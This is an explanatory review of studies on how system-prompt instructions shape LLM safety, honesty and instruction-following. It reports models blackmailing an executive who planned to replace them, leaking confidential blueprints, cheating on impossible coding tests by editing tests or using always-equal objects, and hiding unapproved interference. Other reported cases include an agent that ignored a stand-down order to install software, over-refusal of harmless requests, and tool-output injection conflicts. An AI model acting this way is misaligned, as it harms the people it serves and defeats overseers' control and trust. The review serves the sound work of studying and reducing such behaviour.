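Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the model some evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this evidence passes a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages is d′, so a higher d′ means better judgment. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, and a lower c means the model refuses more often.

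| System prompt | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety clause | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Clause that only adds caution | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Clause that improves judgment | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

On a test that contains only harmful requests, both clauses raise the refusal rate by 10 points and look equally good. A prompt can also lower d′. The fictional characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested made models answer more harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones.

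### System prompts mostly change caution

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied this analysis to 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026). They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, following the instruction hierarchy, treating outside text as data, offering safe partial help, and analyzing harmful text without acting on it. Each family had three levels of clarity with three wordings each, making 72 prompts.

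Vague prompts contained only the priority, such as "Be safety-first when responding". Explicit prompts defined when to apply it, and the clearest prompts added a fallback for uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models answered 600 harmful and 250 safe requests under each prompt.

The table gives each factor's partial eta squared. This is the variation the factor explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the analysis leaves unexplained.

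| Factor | Criterion (c) | Discriminability (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Clarity | .188 | .014 |

The prompt affected caution much more than judgment, which depended mainly on the choice of model. All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts (average c of .302) than under Answer prompts (.553). At the average d′ of about 2.37, a model would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of safe ones under Refuse prompts, compared with 74% and 4% under Answer prompts.

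Answer prompts had a higher d′ (2.46) than Evidence prompts (2.25) and Clarify prompts (2.28), but most other differences between families weren't significant. The low score for Clarify prompts may be partly due to the scoring, which counts a clarifying question about a harmful request as a failure to refuse. Under Clarify prompts, 47.4% of replies asked for clarification, compared with 32.3% under the other families.

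Clearer wording also made models more cautious without reliably improving their judgment. The average c fell from .506 for vague prompts to .435 for explicit ones and .363 for those with a fallback, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The added caution may come from what the clearer prompts mention rather than from their clarity. None of the 24 vague prompts mentions refusing as an option, but prompts with a fallback do in seven of the eight families. One Answer prompt, for instance, adds that the model should refuse clearly harmful requests.

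The regression left out the condition with no system prompt, so it compared safety prompts only with one another. It also averaged over models, so a prompt that improved one model's judgment and worsened another's would show little overall effect on d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the direction of these changes did vary between models.

The evidence on frontier models is thin. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, and just 8 of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were harmful. The main result holds without these three models, as prompt family then explained more of the criterion (.360) and less of discriminability (.063).

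Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, judged the responses without seeing the requests. One person labelled 105 of the frontier models' responses and agreed with the judge on 69%. They agreed on 18 of the 21 responses the person labelled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 the person labelled as safe partial help. The judge labelled 6 of those 27 as refusals, so some of the measured caution may be partial help.

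### Telling an agent when to stop

Rules about how an agent should do a task need a similar test, with some tasks where the agent should hold back and others where it should carry on.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written description. For example, one test might require f(2) to equal 4 and another 5. An agent can't pass both honestly, so every pass counts as cheating.

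The researchers tried four sets of instructions on 103 of these tasks. All four said "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS", and the loosest also asked the agent to pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if it found flawed tests, explain the flaws, and not shape its code to pass them. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest versions. Under the strictest, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, from a high of 92%, and o3's fell to 33%.

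The four versions of the instructions made no statistically significant difference on the original tasks, which the agents could solve honestly. The strict instructions therefore seem to have improved the agents' judgment about when to stop, rather than making them give up more often in general. With only about 100 tasks, though, the test could have missed a drop of several points on the original tasks. The strictest version also changed several lines at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "stop".

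The ban on modifying tests was not enough by itself, partly because it covers only one way to cheat. GPT-5 got past one test without changing the test file by writing a class that counts as equal to any string. The Claude models mostly cheated by breaking the ban. On a harder set of tasks, editing the tests made up more than 79% of their cheating.

That harder set contained 349 tasks from real software projects, and the strict instructions had less effect there. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the tasks with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%. The agents also had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, even if they decided a task was impossible. Giving them a phrase that ended the run and asked for human help cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. An instruction to stop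 may work better when the agent has a way to stop.

Models from early 2026 also responded unevenly to instructions against cheating. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card, such a prompt lowered cheating on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, it lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% on those tasks, though the increase may be noise.

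A stop clause can also change how an agent ends a task, even when the agent wouldn't have edited the tests without it. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) ran seven *ImpossibleBench* tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with two system prompts. One said the tests were outside the agent's scope, and the other told the agent to stop if it found flawed tests. Both listed the same available actions, including stopping and escalating to a human.

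With the same tools, Fable escalated in 6 of 6 runs under the first prompt and in 0 of 7 under the second. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs (p = 0.0006, Fisher's exact test). The two prompts differed in many other lines, but the most likely cause is that Fable took "STOP" literally and ended the run without asking anyone for help. The strictest instructions on the 103 smaller *ImpossibleBench* tasks also included a request to identify and explain the flaw, which Zhang's prompt lacked. A stop clause should therefore also specify whom the agent should tell.

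In the basic version of the experiment, none of the three models edited the tests under either prompt. But Zhang's task message told the agents that the tests contained a contradiction and that no change to the source code could satisfy them, which the agents in *ImpossibleBench* had to discover themselves. Zhang also counted only edits to the tests as violations, so the result doesn't show that newer models have stopped cheating in other ways.

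### Prohibiting harmful acts

Unlike a stop clause, which gives an agent an alternative to cheating, a direct prohibition only rules something out, and it may compete with a goal in the same prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested prohibitions in fictional companies where a model managed the email. The system prompt told the model to serve American interests, and the emails revealed that the company was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the model that day. In one scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive was having an affair. In another, a competitor asked for confidential blueprints.

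The researchers added three lines to the system prompt. The first was "Do not jeopardize human safety", the second banned spreading personal affairs or using them as leverage, and the third banned disclosing confidential information outside the company. With these lines, Claude Opus 4's rate of blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking the blueprints fell from 96% to 75%, with 100 runs per condition. Both effects are large, but the model still leaked the blueprints in three-quarters of runs despite the explicit ban.

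The line that set the model's goal could matter more than the bans. In a version of the blueprint scenario with no threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked in 57% of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, 84% when it was to promote individual autonomy, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. Developers may therefore reduce harm more by rewriting a goal that encourages it than by adding a ban.

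These rates also cover only situations in which the model should hold back. A ban on outside disclosure could stop the model from sending a document to an auditor who is entitled to it, and only a test that includes such requests would show whether it does.

Another problem is that a prohibition may make a scenario look more like a test. In a separate experiment, Anthropic added a notice asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model said the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs, and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It said it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. Its overall blackmail rate was at most 30%, even if every run without a verdict is counted as blackmail, compared with at least 86% in the replacement scenarios without the notice. The notice, which doesn't forbid blackmail, may therefore have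 reduced it about as much as the bans did. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

In May 2026, *From 8B to Frontier* repeated the blackmail scenario on newer and smaller models, 22 in all, with 100 runs per condition. The table shows how often some of them blackmailed the executive:

| Model | No safety instructions | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
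| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The effect of the safety instructions ranged from nothing to about 85 percentage points, and also depended on the type of harm. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, they cut leaking from 54% to 12% and letting an executive die from 91% to 10–13%, but blackmail only fell to 64%. An earlier study by the same group, *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, also found that some blackmail remained on smaller models with a safety line in the prompt: 15% on Gemma 3 12B, 8% on Ministral 8B and 1% on Llama 3.1 70B.

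Instructions can also increase harmful behavior. Telling Ministral 8B that all strategies were acceptable, including the use of personal information, raised its blackmail rate from 18% to 68%. Telling GPT-4.1 that a compliance team would review its actions left its blackmail rate at 71%, compared with 9% with safety instructions.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs in every condition, so a safety clause had little room to lower the rate. The rates are probably this low because later training changed the models' default behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test, so its behavior in a real deployment could differ.

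Old scenarios can make newer models look safer than they are. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new situations in which frontier models misbehave. In one, an agent objected to an experiment that its team had already approved. Over 20 runs per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 and hid it in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 and GPT-5.5 in 7, but both told the team each time. Because the researchers searched for failures and tailored the scenario to a few models, these rates can't be used to rank the models. They are high enough that a prohibition could measurably reduce them, which is no longer true of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models' rates on the original blackmail test.

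### When training replaces the clause

A model that has learned to hold back may no longer need an instruction to do so. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to follow the principle of least privilege, which means using only the access a task requires. For example, an agent asked to suggest a fix for a bug should read the relevant file but not edit it.

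They then tested the original and trained models with a shortened system prompt on 206 tasks, with eight runs each. A run counted as a safe success if the agent completed the task with enough evidence and without using more access than it needed.

| System prompt | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.65% | 97.63% |
| Without the least-privilege wording | 60.92% | 97.63% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% |

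Shortening the prompt to one line lowered the original model's score by 3.70 points and the trained model's by 0.24. But the short version also dropped instructions on how to use the environment, so these drops don't isolate the effect of the safety wording. Removing only the safety wording lowered the original model's score by 0.73 points and did not lower the trained model's. With 1,648 runs per prompt, the standard error of a difference for the original model is about 1.7 points if the runs are independent, so the 0.73-point drop could easily be noise.

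The trained model's success rate was stable across the prompts, but its errors may have changed. It used more access than necessary in 12 runs with the full prompt, 16 without the least-privilege wording and 24 with the one-line prompt. The counts are small, but they suggest that the instructions may still have prevented a few violations.

Training made a privilege instruction more effective in an unfamiliar setting. Tu and Tu used ToolPrivBench, whose 544 scenarios test whether an agent switches to a more powerful tool after a temporary failure, even though the less powerful one would be enough. Without the instruction, the two models did this about equally often (45.2% and 45.0%). Adding it lowered the original model's rate by 4.0 percentage points and the trained model's by 7.2. The trained model seems to have learned a behavior in training but to have needed the instruction to apply it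 in a new setting.

Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half modelled on these scenarios and half taken from the original training. After this training, the instruction had a larger effect, lowering the violation rate from 38.1% to 26.7%. The number of tasks the agent completed barely changed, from 533 to 532. This is better evidence of improved judgment than a fall in violations alone, because an agent that did less would also have completed fewer tasks.

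### Seeking truth or approval

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, raises a similar question about instructions to be honest. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) compared two system prompts. One told the model to put accuracy first, even if that meant disagreeing with the user. The other told it to put the user's satisfaction first and avoid confrontation while still giving a reasonable answer.

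The researchers tested each system prompt with every combination of four kinds of pressure in the user's message, for a total of 32 conditions. The four kinds were demands for obedience, insults, approval that depended on the answer, and an instruction to accept the user's version of reality. Six models answered about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. To measure deference, the researchers had the user suggest a wrong answer and used another model to judge whether the tested model gave in.

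The table shows how much switching from the truth-seeking prompt to the approval-seeking one multiplied the odds of each outcome. Each odds ratio is e^(2β), where β is the regression coefficient, because the regression codes the two prompts as −1 and +1.

| Model | Odds of a correct answer | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | × 0.02 | × 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 0.32 | × 3.2 |
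| Qwen3-Max | × 0.64 | × 2.0 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-32B | × 0.20 | × 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | × 0.22 | × 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | × 0.10 | × 5.1 |

For example, multiplying the odds by 0.20 would lower a model's accuracy from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to about 64%. The approval-seeking prompt lowered accuracy on all six models.

User pressure could almost cancel the difference between the prompts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the approval-seeking prompt multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by about 9.5 when the user did not demand that the model accept their version of reality, but by only 1.1 when the user did. On Qwen3-32B, the multiplier stayed close to 5 either way. Depending on the model, an honesty instruction that works with cooperative users may therefore protect much less against insistent ones.

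The study had no neutral system prompt, so it can't show how much of the difference came from each instruction. The models may have prioritized accuracy by default, in which case the truth-seeking prompt added nothing and the whole difference came from the approval-seeking prompt making answers less accurate.

The users' suggestions were also always wrong, so a model that had only become more reluctant to agree would have scored well on deference, even if it also rejected correct suggestions. A test for this would need to mix right and wrong suggestions and measure how often the model accepts each kind.

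## Which instruction wins when two conflict?

When a system prompt asks for accuracy and a user wants agreement, a model can often partly satisfy both, which makes it hard to tell how much each one influenced the answer. Instructions that can't both be followed make a clearer test. If the library's system prompt limits Mara to three sentences and a member asks for ten, the length of the reply shows which instruction Mara followed.

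One such result isn't enough, because the model may write short replies by default. An experimenter should also swap the instructions, so the system prompt asks for ten sentences and the member asks for at most three. Suppose the system prompt wins 90% of the time in the first arrangement and 20% in the second. The average is 55%, close to the 50% we would expect if the model ignored roles and always followed one of the two instructions. The system role adds little here, and the model's default explains most of the 90%.

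### The instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of instructions by which should prevail in a conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) put the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and third-party text, such as web pages and tool results, last. They argued that models often gave all three the same priority, which let a stranger's web page redirect an assistant.

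Under this ranking, a model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that is compatible with the higher ones. If a system prompt sets up a car sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. If the user's instruction contradicts the system prompt, the model should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

Wallace and colleagues made training data for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts in messages of different rank. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. When instructions conflicted, they generally trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction.

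This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more robust to attempts to override its instructions, and up to 34% more robust to kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests where those requests were designed to resemble attacks. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked much less well than training, although combining the two sometimes gave the best results.

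Later instruction hierarchies have more levels. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages, and tool outputs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and trains the model to prefer the right answer more strongly when the conflicting levels are further apart.

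### Early models often followed the user

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as English or French, capitals or lowercase, and at least ten sentences or fewer than five. One constraint went in the system message and the other in the user's message with the task. Each pair was tested on 100 tasks, then again with the two constraints swapped, for a total of 1,200 prompts. Software checked which constraint each answer satisfied.

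When given a single constraint, the models satisfied it 75% to 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, they satisfied only the system message's constraint in an average of 9.6% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of answers. On the simpler prompts, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised this rate from 47.0% to 63.8% for GPT-4o and from 20.3% to 32.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

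Some of the remaining answers satisfied neither constraint. To separate those failures from the choice between instructions, Geng and colleagues used two further measures:

**priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)**

**constraint bias = (R_A − R_B) / (R_A + R_B)**

R₁ is the share of answers that satisfy only the system's constraint, and R₂ is the share that satisfy only the user's. R_A and R_B are the shares that satisfy constraints A and B when both are in the user's message, averaged over both orders. A bias of 0.5 means that A wins three times as often as B.

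The bias was often larger than 0.5 in magnitude, so models strongly favored many constraints whichever role carried them. All six models favored lowercase over capitals, ten or more sentences over fewer than five, and avoiding given keywords over including them. Other preferences varied by model, with Qwen favoring short texts and Llama 3.1 8B long ones. A system prompt that asks for lowercase would therefore look far more authoritative than one that asks for capitals.

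A low score in this test could mean that the system role has no effect, or that it has a negative one. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated these possibilities with a control condition that puts both instructions in the user's message:

**system authority = rate at which the system's instruction wins − rate at which it wins when both are in the user's message**

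The study tested 41 pairs of instructions about format, wording, style and content on eight open-weight models. Each model followed at least 94% of the instructions when there was no conflict. System authority, the advantage an instruction gets from being in the system prompt rather than the user's message, was positive on three models, at +45 points for Gemma 4 31B and about +20 for gpt-oss-20b and a smaller Gemma 4. It was close to zero on two models, including Gemma 3 27B. That model's chat template has no separate system role and adds the system text to the user's message. System authority was negative on Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models, between −15 and −29 points. On those three models, these instructions would have worked better in the user's message.

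### Newer models and different kinds of conflict

The *Control Illusion* results no longer describe the best models. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, with five runs of each. In some conflicts, a user's request challenged a rule in the system prompt. In others, an instruction in a tool's output, such as an email or web page, interfered with the user's task. The table shows how often the models upheld the higher-ranking requirement:

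| What the requirement covers | System against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
| Permitted targets and settings for tools | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
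| The user's goal and required steps | not tested | 66.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 69.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on conflicts with users and 97.2% on conflicts with tool outputs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. The weakest of the 12 models reported in detail, Qwen3 235B, scored 60.4% and 5.4%. Success on one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee success on the other. For example, Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on conflicts with users but only 61.2% on conflicts with tool outputs.

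Models also obeyed narrow bans more often than broad ones. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2%.

These compliance rates don't show how much the system rule changed behavior, because the benchmark never sends the same user request without the rule. The difference from *Control Illusion* is also partly due to different tests, so it can't measure progress precisely. In the format category, which is closest to the earlier tests, the average was 84.5%, still far above the earlier models' rates.

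The benchmark measures the effect of firmer wording. On 99 conflicts with users, average compliance was 78.3% with a plainly worded rule and 93.2% with one that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. With a third version that also prescribed a refusal, the average fell to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. To count as compliant, answers to the third version had to obey the rule and use the prescribed refusal, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

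Brief warnings about untrusted tool outputs raised average compliance from 63.4% to 69.3%, and detailed warnings raised it to 76.2%. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31%, but the detailed warning raised Grok to 88.9% and Nova only to 35.2%.

### Where a reasoning model goes wrong

A model that breaks the hierarchy may have overlooked the higher-ranking instruction, ranked the two instructions wrongly, or ranked them correctly and then written an answer that contradicts that ranking. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used the reasoning that models write before answering to find the first step that failed. They adapted IHEval, a 2025 benchmark of conflicts between messages of different rank, by placing zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system instruction and the conflicting user instruction.

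The step that failed varied with the model and the task. On rules about the form of the answer, Qwen3.6-35B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when nothing came between them, but it increasingly overlooked the system's instruction as the conversation grew. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety conflicts, it had usually recognized which instruction should win but didn't follow it in its answer. In one safety example, a model reasoned that a secret code must not appear in its answer, then included it. These diagnoses are tentative because they rely on the models' stated reasoning.

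A further test suggests that models can recognize a conflict they fail to handle. The system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight exchanges. Yet when asked separately whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length.

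Kariyappa and Suh tried three ways of using this ability. The simplest added a general reminder of the hierarchy after the user's message. In the second, another copy of the model checked the conversation for a conflict, and the main model started again with a warning that named the conflict. In the third, the model reviewed its own draft and rewrote it if the draft broke a higher-ranking instruction.

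For rules about the form of the answer, the general reminder greatly reduced failures, and a warning about the specific conflict reduced them further. Reviewing the draft worked best, reducing failures by 81% to 99% on Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. This resembles the coding agent that didn't follow a rule in its instruction file but followed a message that pointed out the omission. On ordinary requests, the parallel check increased the median response time by 17%, and the review increased it by 48%.

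In safety conflicts, the general reminder sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 do worse. Against an attacker that adapted to earlier answers, the reminder barely helped GPT-5.3, but the warning about the specific conflict cut successful attacks on that model by 45%.

### What training and a line about precedence can do

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about which instruction should take priority. Their training set had 7,192 examples with rules that software could check. In half of them, another model had rewritten the user's request to conflict with the system prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that satisfied the system prompt's rule.

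They also wrote a short hint for the system prompt, with an instruction to think about how the system and user prompts relate and the sentence "If there is a conflict, the system prompt takes precedence." The table shows scores on IHEval's conflicts. The trained models also had the hint.

| Model | No hint | Hint | Hint and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
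| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

The hint's effect ranged from nothing on Phi to 20 points on Qwen3.6-35B, where it accounted for almost all of the gain. This may explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo improved so much less from a description of the hierarchy than from training, since a more capable model can apply a ranking it reads in the prompt. The hint contains several instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the line about precedence.

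Practice with conflicts was an important part of the training. Qwen3-8B reached only 54.0% when all its training examples were compatible, and 41.1% when the rewards were random. Its score on compatible instructions rose slightly, from 89.0% with the hint alone to 89.9% with both the hint and training, so the model didn't simply learn to ignore users.

OpenAI used a similar approach on GPT-5 mini. It chose rules that are easy to follow, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", so that a failure would show that the model had prioritized the wrong instruction, not that it was unable to follow the right one. A short program graded the answers instead of a model judge. OpenAI also designed the tasks so that the model could not earn a high reward by refusing everything.

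The trained model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developers and users and from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between system and user messages, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. Its win rate in chat against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists both drops under "No capability regressions", but a developer of a chat product might reasonably care about them.

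### The same text in a different message

If the system role has its own effect, moving text from the system prompt to the user's message could change behavior even without a conflict. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or in the user's message ("I am..."). The models then described all 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was.

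For each described group, the researchers took the difference between the most and least negative scores across audiences. On five of the six models, the average difference was 0.06 to 0.34 larger when the system prompt identified the audience than when the user's message did. It was practically the same on GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, described centrists to a socialist as defenders of economic inequality when the system prompt identified the socialist, but gave a neutral description when the user's message did.

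However, the two versions differed in wording as well as placement. Only the system prompt included the instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which could easily produce a partisan answer by itself. The study therefore shows that the two prompts have different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from the system role.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by putting the same block of rules in either the system prompt or the user's message, and found that neither location was better in general. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points on Claude Haiku and 5.1 on Qwen 35B, lowered it by 8.7 points on Gemini Flash and 1.8 on Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 5.

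Placement can also affect how well an agent completes its tasks. *SCOPE* (2025) gave an agent guidelines for GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. The agent succeeded on 46.1% of tasks with the guidelines in the system prompt, 41.2% with them in the user's message and 32.7% without them. The percentages fit a set of 165 tasks. If that is the set size, the two placements differ by only eight tasks, which could be noise.

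Moving text from the system message to the user's message also brings it closer to the question, so what looks like an effect of role could be an effect of position. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tests the same paragraph at the end of the system message, at the start of the user's message and after the answer options. Comparing the first two placements isolates role, because the text barely moves, while comparing the last two isolates position. The distinction also matters in conflict tests, because the user's instruction normally comes last.

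### Instructions of similar standing

Ranking instructions by source helps less when the conflicting instructions have similar standing. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes such a case in a university laboratory that used six agents. The main agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had guidelines to "Be resourceful before asking" but also to ask first about anything uncertain. No guideline covered installing software.

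The main agent recommended installing a new developer tool. A second agent objected, the head of the laboratory agreed to wait, and the second agent told the main agent to stand down. The main agent acknowledged the instruction. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion and then wrote "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking. The agent treated this as approval. Within 12 minutes it had installed 107 components, overwritten a registry of its existing skills, and tried to run a command as administrator.

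The incident shows that an agent can acknowledge a specific instruction and still act against it a few hours later, but not how often this happens. Cuadros and Maiga found no comparable action in about two weeks of earlier operation, which is too short to estimate the rate of a rare failure.

It also does not show that "Be resourceful" caused the installation, because there was no comparison without that line. The forwarded thread, the ambiguous reply, the agent's earlier enthusiasm for the tool and its unrestricted access to the computer could all have contributed. When questioned later, the agent said that the tool's benefits seemed to invalidate the order to stand down, but it could have produced that explanation afterwards. Cuadros and Maiga recommend enforcing such decisions in software, which would have blocked the installation whatever the cause.

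A factorial experiment in an isolated copy of the system could test whether deleting "Be resourceful" or moving the order to stand down into the agent's permanent guidelines makes such an installation less likely.

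## What happens to each instruction as the prompt grows?

Having many instructions in a prompt can cause a model to break one of them, even if nothing contradicts it. Two measures of this are the per-rule rate, which is the average share of rules that a reply satisfies, and the all-met rate, which is the share of replies that satisfy every rule. The all-met rate falls much faster as the number of rules grows, and it matters more when a single violation makes a reply unusable.

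### One rule or all of them

Suppose a model satisfies each rule with probability p, and breaking one rule makes it no more or less likely to break another. With n rules:

**all-met rate = pⁿ**

If a model follows each rule 98% of the time, it follows all of them in 82% of replies when there are 10 rules, but in only 20% when there are 80. The per-rule rate is the same in both cases, so a drop in the share of replies that follow every rule doesn't show that any clause has become weaker.

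In practice, failures aren't fully independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules that software could check. A reply with the wrong number of sentences tended to fail every rule that depended on the sentence count. Shared failures make the share of replies that meet every rule higher than the formula predicts.

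Averaging over easy and hard cases has the same effect. If a model satisfies each of eight rules 90% of the time on half of its requests and 10% of the time on the other half, the average is 50%. The formula then predicts an all-met rate of 0.4%, but the true rate is about 21.5%. In Vasileva's averages, models given eight rules satisfied each one about 41% of the time. The formula predicts an all-met rate below 0.1%, but the actual rate was 5.7%. Much of that gap probably comes from averaging over models of very different ability.

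The formula can also greatly overestimate how often a model follows every rule if p comes from testing each rule alone. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) added up to ten compatible rules to the same writing tasks. At ten rules, multiplying the success rates of rules tested alone gave an estimate that differed from the actual rate of following all ten by an average of 34 percentage points. When they used each rule's success rate alongside the other nine, the difference was only 2 points. Most of the error therefore came from rules becoming harder to follow when other rules were present.

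Compliance fell far more for some rules than for others. In a coding version of the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance with the same limit fell from 97% to 2%.

Using a model as the judge can make this decline look smaller. With ten rules, 21.3% of replies satisfied all of them when checked by software, compared with 65.7% when judged by GPT-4o.

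### How quickly compliance falls

Much of the recent work builds on *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) reanalyzed the results for 24 model configurations and found that they followed each instruction 92% to 100% of the time with 10 words, but 7% to 69% of the time with 500.

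Those numbers are now out of date for the best models. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI applications, reran the test in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that current models could include all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words at most list lengths up to 5,000, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted nearly half by 2,000. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks about 50 of them.

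Mixed rules are harder. *Prompt Design at Scale* asked five models for short essays under 10 to 160 rules, with 4,800 scored trials in total. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest named words to include or avoid. The table gives the all-met rates:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
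|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
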